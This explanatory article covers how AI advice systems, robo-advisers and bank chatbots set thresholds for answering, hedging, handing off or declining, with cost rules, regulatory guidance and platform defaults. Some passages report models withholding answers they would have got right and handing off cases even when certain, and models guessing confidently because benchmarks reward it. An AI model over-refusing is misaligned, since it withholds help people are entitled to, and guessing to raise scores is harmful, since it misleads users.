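# Decline, hedge and hand-off thresholds in AI advice systems

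## What the thresholds are and how one is chosen

An AI advice system is software, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions people would otherwise take to a professional, such as questions about money, health or the law. Few such systems answer everything. The companies that build or run them set rules for when the system answers plainly, adds a warning, hands the person to a human or declines to answer. A threshold is the value or condition at which the system switches from one of these actions to another.

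Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether to move $80,000 from a former employer's pension into her new employer's plan. The chatbot could answer plainly that she should, because the new plan charges lower fees. It could hedge by giving the same answer and adding that some older pensions carry guarantees that are lost in a transfer, so she should have an adviser look at the papers before she signs. It could hand off the question to one of the bank's advisers, who would read it and reply. Or it could decline, telling her only that it does not discuss pension transfers.

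Researchers use other terms, often loosely. "Escalation" and "deferral" usually mean a hand-off, while "abstention" and "rejection" can mean either a hand-off or a decline, since the model's answer is withheld in both cases. The difference matters to the customer. A message that tells her to consult a financial adviser without answering her question is a decline unless an adviser receives the question.

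### Hard rules and confidence scores

Some thresholds depend on a stated fact. The bank might send every question about a transfer above $50,000 to an adviser. This hard rule applies whatever the model's confidence, so the customer with $80,000 goes to a human even if the model would get cases like hers right 999 times in 1,000. Hard rules are easy to check because a checker needs only the amount and the outcome. But this one ignores everything about the case except the amount, so a simple $80,000 transfer between two ordinary plans goes to an adviser, while a $45,000 pension with a valuable guarantee does not. The rule also has no effect if the system doesn't know the amount, for instance because the customer never mentioned it.

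Other thresholds use a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the system's answer is to be right. Developers can ask the model to state this as a percentage. They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability the model assigns to "true". Or they can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Abstain or Escalate*, a practitioner's essay, recommends this last method, although asking five times costs five times as much as asking once.

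However the score is produced, it needs a known relation to the truth. Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the share of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated system, about 90 of every 100 answers that score 90% are right. Percentages that models state in words tend to be poorly calibrated. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the average gap between score and accuracy in four models. The gap was 16 to 27 percentage points for confidence stated in words, and 3 to 11 points for scores that they had recalibrated using a set of answers whose accuracy they already knew.

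Even a well-calibrated confidence score is useless for a threshold unless it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, had several language models sort support tickets into eight categories. GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples in its prompt, gave every ticket a confidence of 100% and sorted 46% of them correctly. Recalibration lowered the confidence to 48%, again for every ticket. That is close to the model's actual accuracy, but when all tickets have the same score, any threshold lets through either all of them or none.

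Calibration is also specific to the kind of question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, recalibrated the scores of twelve versions of small open models on one collection of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to a different collection. Under a scoring rule that penalizes errors, the result was worse than giving no answers. A bank that calibrates its chatbot on questions about card fees should probably not trust its scores on questions about pension transfers.

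Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself, and a higher threshold lowers it. When Moon recalibrated and tested on the same kind of questions, the models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75% they answered 17% of the questions and got 82% of those right, and at 90% they answered only 4%, with 89% right. These were weak models on hard questions. A stronger model would lose less coverage at each step, but raising the threshold always reduces coverage in exchange for accuracy, so someone has to decide how much coverage to give up.

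### The cost rule

The usual way to decide goes back to Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, a paper on pattern-recognition systems that may refuse a doubtful case. The system should answer when the expected cost of an error is below the cost of not answering. Write *p* for the probability that the answer is right, *W* for the cost of a wrong answer and *H* for the cost of a hand-off, and let a right answer cost nothing. Answering then costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, and the system should answer when

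(1 − *p*) × *W* < *H*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *H*/*W*.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of a hand-off. If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a hand-off, the threshold is 80%; if it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 99%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold gives a lower cost than any other, provided that the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. They also work out the effect of miscalibrated scores. If every score is five points too high, a threshold of 97% works like one of 92%, and the system answers cases that it should have handed off.

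The costs in the pension example are invented but not absurd. A wrong plain answer costs $2,000, mostly in lost benefits. A hand-off costs $60 of an adviser's time. A hedge costs $30 whether or not the answer is right, because some customers will pay or wait for an unnecessary check. If the answer is wrong, the hedge costs another $500, a quarter of the $2,000, assuming that three in four customers heed the warning, find the mistake and do not transfer. The table gives the expected cost of each response at four levels of confidence.

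| Confidence | Plain answer | Hedge | Hand-off | Cheapest | Cheapest if a hand-off costs $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $20 | $35 | $60 | Plain answer | Plain answer |
| 96% | $80 | $50 | $60 | Hedge | Hedge |
| 90% | $200 | $80 | $60 | Hand-off | Hedge |
| 70% | $600 | $180 | $60 | Hand-off | Hand-off |

The exact thresholds are the confidence levels at which two options cost the same. A plain answer and a hedge cost the same when 2,000 × (1 − *p*) = 30 + 500 × (1 − *p*), which gives a chance of error, 1 − *p*, of 30/1,500, or 2%. A hedge and a hand-off cost the same when 30 + 500 × (1 − *p*) = 60, which gives a chance of error of 30/500, or 6%. The bank's chatbot should therefore answer plainly above 98% confidence, hedge from 94% to 98%, and hand off below 94%.

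Now suppose the adviser's time becomes more expensive, so that a hand-off costs $120. The upper threshold stays at 98%, because it doesn't depend on the cost of a hand-off. The lower one falls to 82%, because a hedge is now cheaper than a hand-off until the chance of error reaches 90/500, or 18%. A customer whose answer scores 90% used to reach a human and now reads a warning. Her answer is still wrong one time in ten, and a wrong transfer would still cost her $2,000. The threshold moved only because the adviser's time became more expensive. Staffing costs move thresholds in practice too, as they did with alert limits at U.S. Bank.

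The sum also adds the bank's $60 to the customer's $2,000 without distinguishing who bears each loss. Suppose the bank counts only its own losses and expects to compensate one wrong answer in ten. Its average cost is then $200 for a wrong plain answer and $50 for a wrong hedge. With the hand-off back at $60 and the hedge still at $30, the same formula and model give a plain answer above 80% confidence, a hedge between 40% and 80%, and a hand-off below 40%. I would not call either set of thresholds a miscalculation. They differ because they count different parties' losses, and Chow's rule does not determine whose losses should count.

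The hedge is useful only if enough people heed it. Suppose that half of the warned customers go ahead anyway, so that a wrong hedge costs $1,000 instead of $500. At 97% confidence, all three responses then have an expected cost of $60. Above that confidence the plain answer is cheapest, and below it the hand-off is, so the hedge is never the best choice. A bank that relies on warnings therefore needs to know how many customers act on them, which depends mostly on the customers rather than the model.

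### Decline or hand-off

These calculations have so far left out declining, which we can also give a fixed cost for the customer's trouble in finding help elsewhere. If that cost is $100 and a hand-off costs $60, handing off is cheaper at every level of confidence, and the bank should never decline. If declining costs $50, the bank should never hand off, and should decline whenever confidence is below 96%. The model's confidence does not affect the choice between the two because the customer never sees its answer in either case.

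Practitioners still often use confidence to choose between declining a question and handing it off. *Abstain or Escalate* proposes two thresholds, so that the system hands off questions with middling scores and declines those with low ones. On this view, if a question scores 0.65, a human can correct the answer in five minutes, but if it scores 0.4, no reviewer can help. This design can be sound, but it assumes that human review is worth less when the model's confidence is low. That assumption is plausible for questions without a good answer, such as where share prices will be next year. It looks wrong for a question about an old pension with an unusual guarantee, where the model's score may be low because such schemes are rare in its training data, but an adviser can read the scheme's rules.

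The cost of a hand-off is not always fixed. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, includes the expected harm from the reviewer's errors in the cost of review. If the bank's advisers get one pension case in a hundred wrong and each error costs $2,000, the full cost of a hand-off is $80, and the lower threshold in the example moves from 94% to 90%. If the advisers make more errors on cases where the model is less confident, the cost of a hand-off rises as confidence falls, and a separate threshold for declining can make sense.

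The same study's rule allows much less risk of error when the model predicts a safe day, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. This is also true of advice. Wrong advice to move a pension may be impossible to undo, while wrong advice to leave it alone may cost a year of higher fees. If the second mistake costs $400, and the only options are a plain answer and a $60 hand-off, the system needs 85% confidence to say "leave it" and 97% to say "move it". A single threshold would therefore be too strict for the first answer or too lax for the second.

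### When the costs or the scores are uncertain

Chow's rule requires comparable losses for errors and refusals. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that these can be hard to set when the two come in different units, such as a patient's health and a doctor's time. An organisation can instead set a maximum error rate among answered cases and answer as many as that allows, or fix the share of cases it answers and keep errors as low as possible within it. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the expected loss from error in each case. A 94% threshold could therefore come from an estimate of losses, an error target, or a manager's wish that the chatbot handle four-fifths of the traffic, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

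Chow's rule also depends on accurate confidence scores. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the rule is not appropriate when the scores are inexact estimates from data, which in practice they always are. A common remedy is to try several thresholds on past cases with known outcomes and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. Gupta did this with a simple classifier that counts words, using a penalty of 1 for each ticket sorted by a human and 5 for each wrong route. Chow's rule gives a threshold of 80% for these penalties. On the trial tickets, however, the average penalty per ticket was 0.461 with a threshold of 60% and 0.537 with one of 80%, which suggests that when this classifier gave a score of 60%, its chance of being right was much higher. On fresh tickets, the 60% threshold cut wrong routes from 15.3% to 3.5%.

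A system can also have a threshold that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models a series of decisions, told them how accurate a prediction in each case was likely to be, and asked whether to act on the prediction or hand the case to a human. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand off half of its cases. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same maker. The estimate for Llama 3.3 70B was above 100%, meaning that it would hand off most cases even when the prediction was certain to be right. Newer models will have different values. A company that swaps one model for another and changes nothing else may shift its threshold by tens of percentage points without noticing.

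Part of the reason may be how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the cost rule to test scores. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of three points makes the threshold 75%. Most popular tests have no penalty, so the threshold is zero and a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors.

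### What a threshold bought in one study

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions to measure the trade-off between making fewer errors and answering fewer questions. Each model lists the pieces of information it would need to answer, gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1, and answers only if the average score reaches the threshold. When the models reasoned step by step and always answered, they got 13.1% of all questions wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, they got 8.9% wrong and withheld an answer on 12.3%. In 68.7% of the withheld cases, the same model had answered correctly when it had to answer.

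More than two of every three refusals withheld a good answer from the user. In 1,000 questions the method removes 42 wrong answers and withholds 123, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least about three times as bad as a hand-off. In the pension example, a wrong plain answer is 33 times as bad. Withholding 12.3% of questions at random would have lowered the error rate to about 11.5%. Using the scores lowered it further, but they were still far from cleanly separating right answers from wrong ones.

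The number 0.90 means little in itself here, and Şenol does not treat it as a calibrated probability. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 increased the share of answers withheld only from 5.4% to 6.2%, because the scores clustered near the top of the scale. Raising it to 0.90 then doubled that share. The effect also varied by model, with GPT-5.5 answering 92% of the questions at 0.90 and DeepSeek Flash 76%. These results come from quiz questions with fixed options, and open questions about someone's own pension are likely to be harder to score.

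### Where the value sits

A threshold can be stored in several places. Training can put it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can also be written in the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident", with a number in place of *t*. Some systems combine the two. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how to train a single model to follow whatever target the prompt contains. A programmer can write the threshold into program code, as a line that compares the score with 0.94, or into configuration, meaning settings kept apart from the code and the weights. If a bank rents its chatbot, the threshold may be stored on the supplier's platform, either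 on a settings page that the bank can open or in software that it cannot. One system may keep different thresholds in several of these places, which differ in who can edit a threshold and what record an edit leaves.

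## Robo-advisers: screening questions that regulators want documented

A robo-adviser is a program that recommends investments to a client with little or no involvement from a human adviser. The client enters how much she wants to invest and answers questions about her goals, how long she can leave the money alone and how much risk she can accept. The program then matches her to one of a few portfolios, typically of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many shares or bonds and trade like a single share. Its thresholds for declining, hedging or handing off are mostly fixed rules applied to her answers. Regulators were publishing guidance on such rules by 2016, well before chatbots built on language models reached bank customers.

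Some clients should not get a portfolio. Ruth, a hypothetical client, wants to invest a $3,000 bonus. She owes $6,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and has no savings. Putting the bonus toward the card would save her about $660 in interest over a year, while a portfolio that returned 6% would earn her $180. If she invested the bonus and her car broke down, she would have to sell her funds at whatever price they fetched or borrow more on the card. A competent adviser would tell her to deal with the debt first. A robo-adviser that only recommends portfolios can't give her that advice, so it should stop her from investing.

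### How the screening works

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sets out the process in *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016). Under the guide, a firm should explain at the outset what its tool does and does not advise on, and the client should actively show that her question fits. In one example, a tool displays a notice that it builds ETF portfolios and does not advise on repaying debt or keeping a cash reserve. A pop-up message then prompts the client to accept those limits. Ruth would accept them because she wants to invest.

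The firm should also filter out anyone who wants advice on a topic the tool doesn't cover, or for whom the advice is not appropriate. For example, if a tool does not cover mortgages, ASIC expects it to tell clients so and ask whether they would like advice about repaying theirs. Clients who answer yes have to leave the tool. A similar question about credit cards would not stop Ruth, because she wants advice on investing. To stop her, the tool would have to ask how much she owes and apply a rule to the answer. ASIC leaves it to the firm to write that rule and choose the amount.

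The Monetary Authority of Singapore's consultation paper *Provision of Digital Advisory Services* (2017) describes "knock-out" questions that screen out clients who need to preserve their capital or cannot afford to lose the sum they invest. Hamblin's *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (2018) reports that the final guidelines of October 2018 kept these questions. They might not screen out Ruth, who can't really afford to lose $3,000 but may well say she can because she had not counted on the bonus.

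The 2017 paper also proposed case-by-case exemptions from the duty to collect full information about a client's finances, including income and debts. Only fully automated services that recommended simple ETFs would qualify. The regulator reasoned that these funds are cheap and diversified, and that clients of such services tend to make their own decisions. In return, a firm would have to show that its knock-out questions worked, and warn clients that its recommendations ignored their financial circumstances. Under such an exemption, the firm might never ask Ruth about her card. She would get a hedge, in the form of a portfolio and a warning, when she needed a decline or a hand-off.

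Suppose the tool does ask, and Ruth, who has said she won't need the money for five years, now says she has nothing set aside for emergencies. ASIC gives the firm three options when answers conflict: point out the conflict and let her change her input, contact her to clear it up, or filter her out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore suggested pop-up alerts or a behind-the-scenes check that flags the answers for follow-up. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *DA-2 Algorithm Governance* (2019) is stricter and provides for controls that suspend advice when two or more answers to the risk questions conflict, so a single contradiction is enough.

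A pop-up is cheap to build, but it shows Ruth which answer to change. She can go back, claim a few months' savings and carry on. ASIC recognises that clients may "play around" with their inputs, and considers it good practice to have them confirm that their answers are accurate before the tool issues its advice. But it does not list discarded answers among the records firms should keep, so a reviewer of Ruth's file might find only her final, consistent answers.

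If the tool does stop her, the next step depends on whether the firm employs advisers. In one of ASIC's examples, the firm does. Its tool stops when it finds that a client's circumstances are more complicated than usual, and alerts an adviser, who contacts the client. The adviser can read the answers she has already entered, and checks them with her and fills the gaps. From then on the adviser is responsible for the advice and for acting in the client's best interests. This is a good hand-off because the client does not have to start again.

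ASIC does not require every firm to work this way, and a purely automated one can turn Ruth away. The Singapore paper says only that clients who fail the knock-out questions may need to consider a human adviser, which amounts to a decline unless the firm makes the referral. The firm has a financial reason to decline. At an assumed annual fee of 0.5%, Ruth's $3,000 would bring in $15 a year, so an hour of an adviser's time would cost more than she would pay in several years.

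### What the firm should write down

Regulators in Australia and Singapore both want firms to document how their tools make these decisions. The table summarises ASIC's guide and Singapore's guidelines, and includes one detail from the 2017 consultation.

| | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | Design documents that set out the algorithm's purpose, scope and design, with decision trees or decision rules where relevant | Documents that describe the design and development of the algorithms |
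| Testing | A written strategy with test cases and results; tests before launch and regularly afterwards | Tests with hypothetical inputs, before launch and when the tool changes |
| Changes | Records of all changes over the past seven years; controls on access | Appointed people who approve changes; controls on access |
| Checks on advice | A qualified person reviews a sample | A qualified adviser reviews a sample of completed transactions (2017 proposal) |
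| Responsibility | At least one responsible manager who meets the training standards for human advisers; internal sign-off | The board and senior managers |

Suppose an Australian firm screens out any client who owes more than $2,000 on credit cards and has less than one month's spending in savings. The design documents should include this rule. The test file should contain an invented client like Ruth, the expected result and the actual result. If the firm later raises the debt limit to $5,000, it should record the change, and ASIC suggests storing the old version of the algorithm. Even years later, an examiner could then work out which rule applied when Ruth filled in the form.

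Most of these points are ASIC's expectations rather than legal requirements. ASIC writes "must" where the law imposes a duty, and "should" or "expect" when describing how it thinks firms would normally comply. A firm may comply in another way, but ASIC is then more likely to make inquiries. The law does require firms that give personal advice to keep records for seven years showing how they met their duty to act in clients' best interests. ASIC last amended the guide, *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), in March 2022 and still listed it on its website in September 2026.

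A firm that buys its tool from a software company remains responsible for the advice. ASIC does not expect the firm's staff to understand the code, but someone there should understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm. The firm therefore cannot disregard a threshold because a supplier set it. But this requirement does not make a particular person responsible for each threshold, since one manager may answer for the whole service without having approved the $2,000 limit. Singapore comes a little closer to assigning that responsibility by having the board appoint the people who approve changes.

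The European Union regulates robo-advice under its general suitability rules, which require that an investment fit the client. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, issued *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* so that all member states would apply those rules in the same way. The guidelines' definition of robo-advice includes semi-automated systems if clients use them directly. A service like the one in ASIC's example, where software collects the answers and an adviser sometimes takes over, would therefore count.

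### Targeted support in the UK

In the UK, rules for a new service called targeted support have applied since April 2026. *COBS 9B Targeted support* (2026), a chapter in the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, lets firms help people with pension and investment decisions using limited information. The firm defines a group of people in a similar situation, called a consumer segment, and prepares one suggestion for all of them without fully assessing each person's circumstances.

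The FCA distinguishes "including characteristics", which may place a person in a segment, from "excluding characteristics", which keep them out regardless of anything else. A firm might, for example, design a suggestion for people who have held more than £10,000 in cash for over a year, and exclude anyone who carries a credit card balance. The firm has to specify each exclusion in advance as a hard rule. If Ruth were in Britain, she would not qualify, because she doesn't have the required savings and carries a credit card balance.

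The default also differs from that of a knock-out questionnaire, which lets a client through unless one of her answers rules her out. Under the FCA's conduct rules (2026), a firm may make a suggestion only after using reasonable skill and care to establish that the client fits a segment. CMS's *Targeted support*, a law firm's note on the near-final rules, explains that firms may not rely on assumptions that are material to whether the suggestion is suitable, so a firm that hasn't asked Ruth about her debts could hardly assume she has none.

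Firms must also consider other information they hold about a customer if it may affect the suitability of the suggestion, according to the FCA's *Targeted support*, a page of guidance on designing segments. If Ruth's card came from the bank offering the service, the bank would have to take the debt into account even if its questionnaire did not cover cards. An investment app with no access to her card account would have to rely on what she told it.

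CMS reports that segments must be "sufficiently granular" but not so detailed that people would associate them with individual advice. The FCA considers that targeted support probably can't address someone's situation if the firm would have to examine her circumstances comprehensively to find a suitable suggestion. The firm should exclude such people rather than add questions until it is running a full advice service, so some of these thresholds will be crude by design.

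The FCA's rulebook has a separate section of guidance, *COBS 9B.7 When a firm is unable to provide a ready-made suggestion* (2026), on the steps a firm should take for people who end up without a suggestion. *Cheat sheet FCA's new targeted support regime summary*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that firms must regularly review the outcomes of the service and that the FCA expects them to keep records that help the regulator supervise them.

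### Reading the rules and testing them

Once a firm has written down a hard rule, a reader such as an examiner can find its faults before anyone runs the software. The $2,000 rule stops a client only if she has both too much debt and too little saved. Someone who owes $40,000 on credit cards but has five weeks' spending in the bank would pass, which may be a mistake.

Tests with invented clients then show whether the software follows the document. A tester enters Ruth's answers and changes only the debt, to $1,999, $2,000 and $2,001. The tool should stop only the last. A tester who knew only that the limit lay between $0 and $10,000 could try $5,000, see whether the tool stopped the client, and keep halving the range. Ten tries would narrow it to less than $10. This works because a fixed rule gives the same result every time and depends on a few stated facts. Ten tries would establish much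 less about a general-purpose chatbot, which may answer differently when someone rephrases the question.

These tests are also limited because their invented clients answer truthfully. The tester enters a debt of $6,000 because it is in the script, but a real client in Ruth's position may forget a store card, misread the question or change her answer after a pop-up. A tool can therefore pass every test in the file and still let through many of the people the rule should stop.

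### What the documents leave out

An examiner using ASIC's list would learn that the limit is $2,000, but not necessarily why. The firm could have based it on an estimate of clients' losses or on a wish to turn fewer of them away, as with the 94% threshold in the pension example. The requirement that somebody understand the rationale helps, but that person may leave, and design documents can include a rule's purpose without a justification for its number. The examiner would have trouble judging whether a later change to $5,000 was a correction or a way to win more business.

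The list does not include a count of clients stopped, either. ASIC regards the number as informative, since it warns that it is more likely to scrutinise a service in which every client ends up with advice. But a service that stops one client in a thousand would not fit that description. Suppose 10,000 people start the questionnaire in a year, the $2,000 rule stops 400 of them, and 300 of those change an answer and pass. The rule would have kept out only 100 people, even if the design documents, test results and change records were all in order. To detect this, the firm would have to log each threshold crossing and link it to any later attempt by the same client.

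Finding out what happened to those 100 people is even harder. Both regulators want a qualified person to review samples, but ASIC's samples come from the advice the tool provided, and Singapore proposed sampling completed transactions. Such a review could identify a client like Ruth whom the tool failed to stop, but it would miss anyone the tool stopped for no good reason, because that person received no advice and made no transaction. Below-threshold testing would also sample stopped clients and ask an adviser whether each should have been stopped.

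Wrongly turning a client away can also do harm. ASIC estimated that only about 20% of Australian adults seek personal advice and saw robo-advice as a cheap option for the rest, so some of the people a tool turns away will probably get no advice. If a tool gives bad advice, ASIC expects the firm to trace the affected clients and compensate their losses, but it sets out no similar procedure for clients whom a faulty rule turned away.

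### Who can see the rules

Clients see the questions and some description of the service, but generally only the firm and its regulator see the decision rules. The law firm Allens (2016), commenting on a draft of the Australian guide, thought that much of the proposed documentation was well designed to help with an ASIC review and would also help firms defend themselves against claims. ASIC wants clients to understand the scope and limits of the advice, but does not ask firms to give clients the decision tree.

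In Singapore, firms should tell clients in writing about their algorithms' assumptions, limitations and risks, when the firm may override the algorithms, and any significant adjustments to them. Whether a new debt limit counts as significant is a matter of judgment. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *DA-1.3 Client On boarding and Profiling* (2019) requires firms to describe the approach behind the algorithm but lets them keep the detailed method private.

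Keeping the thresholds private may stop some clients from adjusting their answers, but a client who can retake the questionnaire can find the limits anyway, just as a tester can. Publishing the thresholds would tell honest clients why a service had turned them away.

The UK regime gives clients more information. Firms must tell them the characteristics of the relevant segment, as A&O Shearman notes, and the FCA counts exclusions among those characteristics. If a firm mistakenly sent Ruth a suggestion meant for people without card debt, she could notice the mistake herself.

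## Bank chatbots: default settings and the right to reach a person

A robo-adviser asks its own questions, so its rules can refer to exact answers, such as $2,000 of card debt. A bank's chatbot starts from whatever the customer types and has to match the message to a known type of request before it can apply most rules. Many banks buy the software for this, and it often comes with a default threshold. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots. Truist had built its assistant on Amazon Lex, and Wells Fargo had built one on Google's cloud platform.

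### How the chatbot sorts a message

Suppose Ruth writes to her bank's chatbot about her credit card: "My payment is due today and the app won't take it." The chatbot has a list of requests it can handle, called intents, such as "pay card bill" or "dispute a charge", and the bank has written sample phrases for each. A classifier compares Ruth's message with these samples and gives each intent a score between 0 and 1. It might score "pay card bill" at 0.55 and "report a fault" at 0.20. If the top score reaches the threshold, the chatbot gives the bank's prepared reply for that intent. Otherwise, it uses a fallback, a response for messages that don't fit any intent on the list.

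Lex does this by ranking possible intents, and the threshold determines where the fallback enters the list, according to the Amazon Web Services reference page *nluIntentConfidenceThreshold*. At a threshold of 0.40, the chatbot treats Ruth's message as a request to pay her bill. At 0.60, the fallback would be first in the list and the chatbot would act on it instead.

A fallback can be a decline or a hand-off. Rasa's *Confidence and Fallback Intents*, from the older documentation of a framework for building chatbots, gives the example of asking the user to rephrase, which for Ruth would be a decline. AWS's *How can I override the default error handling in Amazon Lex?* mentions passing the conversation to a human agent as one use of the fallback, but the bank has to set that up.

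Some products use two thresholds. Cognigy's *Thresholds* describes score boundaries that determine whether the chatbot accepts an intent, asks the customer to confirm it, or rejects it. The confirmation question checks whether the chatbot has understood the customer. It doesn't warn that the answer may be wrong, so it isn't a hedge.

### The default values

Lex's default threshold is 0.4, according to *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, a post on Amazon's support forum. Google Cloud's *NluSettings* gives a default of 0.3 for Dialogflow CX, Google's equivalent. Rasa's default is a named constant in its code, and developers can override it in a configuration file.

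Amazon Bedrock Guardrails instead checks an answer that a language model has already written. It needs a reference text as well as the customer's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. One score measures how well the answer agrees with the text, and another measures how relevant it is to the question. The threshold has no default, so the developer has to enter a number.

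| Platform | Threshold | Default | What the score measures | Where staff change it | What the platform can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Lex V2 | nluIntentConfidenceThreshold | 0.4 | Fit between message and intent | The bot's settings | Possible intents with their scores |
| Google Dialogflow CX | classification_threshold | 0.3 | Fit between message and intent | The settings of each part of the conversation | A "no-match" event if the score is too low |
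| Rasa | threshold | A constant in the code | Fit between message and intent | A configuration file | The predicted intent and its score |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | threshold | None; the developer must choose | Agreement with a reference text, or relevance to the question | The guardrail's settings or a configuration template | The score, the threshold in force and the action |

If a bank sets Dialogflow's threshold to 0.0, perhaps so that the chatbot never falls back, the software uses 0.3 instead, so the stored number can mislead a reader. Dialogflow also allows a separate threshold for each language in each "flow", or part of the conversation. A bank with ten flows in English and Spanish could have 20 thresholds, and an examiner who asked for "the threshold" would see only one of them.

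Similar thresholds on different platforms are not equivalent either. NICE's *Fallback and Safety Nets* gives a default of 40% for its CXone chatbots, but this applies to a score for the chatbot's next action, while Lex's 0.4 applies to a score for the customer's request. Even on one platform, developers choose very different values. In *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, a Rasa user with a threshold of 0.7 asks whether to lower it, because many correct predictions score about 0.6. The reply calls this "an open research question" that depends on the data. The configuration file in *Fallback issues and policy advice*, from the same forum, sets a threshold of 0.05, which would accept almost every prediction.

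The threshold alone also doesn't determine who gets the fallback. The Lex post describes an insurance chatbot built with the default settings and tested with a message from a widow who wanted her husband's name removed from a policy. The right intent scored 0.78, nearly twice the threshold, but Lex still used the fallback. The author blamed the length of the message. This is one report of one test, but an examiner who knew only the threshold and the score would have predicted the wrong result.

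Amazon has since added an option to have a language model help sort messages. In one mode described in AWS's *Assisted NLU*, the language model sorts every message first. In the other, Lex uses it when the ordinary score is below the threshold or when Lex would otherwise use the fallback. The option is off by default, according to AWS's *NluImprovementSpecification*. Turning it on could change which customers get the fallback even if the threshold stays at 0.4.

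### Who can change the value, and what the records show

On all four platforms, the bank itself can change the threshold, and it decides which employees have access to do so. AWS notes that changing a guardrail's threshold through its configuration template causes no interruption, so no outage would alert customers to the change.

The supplier can also change the threshold's effect without changing its value. AWS's *nluIntentConfidence*, which covers an older version of Lex, warns that scores may change as Amazon improves the product. If an update lowers the typical score for disputed charges from 0.45 to 0.38, a bank with a threshold of 0.4 will start sending those customers to the fallback, even though its record of settings will show no change.

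To explain a single threshold crossing, a reviewer needs the score and the threshold that applied at the time. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists both, along with the action taken. Lex's results contain the score and, according to AWS's *Interpretation*, whether Lex or a language model on Bedrock interpreted the message. They don't contain the threshold, so the reviewer would have to find it in a record of the chatbot's settings. An example from Cyara, a company that tests chatbots, shows a no-match event in Dialogflow with an empty list of alternative intents. A reviewer can see from this that the chatbot recognised nothing, but not how close it came to a match.

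The software only returns this information, which becomes an audit log if the bank stores it, protects it and can search it. Changes to the settings also need a record. Amazon and Google both offer general audit services that can record which account changed a setting and when. Rasa's threshold is a line in a text file, so the record of its changes depends on the developers' version control. None of these tools records the reason for a change unless someone writes it down.

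### What the score leaves out

Suppose Ruth asks, "Should I pay the minimum on my card this month, or more?" The classifier might score "pay card bill" at 0.95 because her message shares many words with the bank's samples. The chatbot then explains how to make the minimum payment. The reply is on the right topic but doesn't tell her whether to pay more, and if she takes it as advice, she will go on paying 22% interest on most of her debt. Her message would still score 0.95 if the bank's prepared reply gave the wrong due date, because the reply is not an input to the classifier.

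The classifier's confidence score isn't necessarily the probability that the intent is right. Rasa warns developers that it is "not a true probability that the prediction is correct", and AWS calls Lex's score relative rather than absolute. Rasa suggests running the classifier on test messages and comparing the scores of right and wrong predictions. That is sensible, but it only shows how well the classifier sorts messages. If it sorts 95% of them correctly, and the prepared reply suits 80% of the customers whose messages are sorted correctly, about 76% of customers get a suitable reply.

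If Lex's score were a calibrated probability of a right answer, the cost rule would justify a threshold of 0.4 only when a wrong answer cost about 1.7 times as much as a hand-off. That ratio may be reasonable for a question about branch opening hours, but it is hard to defend for one about debt, where a wrong answer costs far more than a few minutes of an employee's time. A bank that keeps the default for every topic is using a threshold that the supplier chose without knowing the bank's costs.

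Guardrails comes closer to what the bank needs because it scores the answer. But an answer can fully agree with the bank's leaflet on minimum payments, be relevant to Ruth's question and still be bad advice for her. *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, a tutorial, uses thresholds of 0.6 and suggests that a financial company may need higher ones, which would block more answers. It gives no figure for these, and the right value would depend on how the scores relate to errors in that company's own answers.

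### Instructions without a number

Newer assistants can use a language model both to write replies and to decide when to involve a human. The bank might instruct it to "escalate when unsure", but an examiner can't tell from that instruction whether the model will hand off below 60% confidence or below 90%. The bank also can't adjust the instruction by a small, measured amount, as it could by moving a threshold from 0.40 to 0.45. Changing "unsure" to "at all unsure" would probably produce more hand-offs, but the bank would have to run both versions on the same cases to find out how many.

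The same sentence may also work differently after a change of model, since the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely in how readily they handed off. The bank's log might show that hand-offs had fallen by half, but it would contain no scores to explain why.

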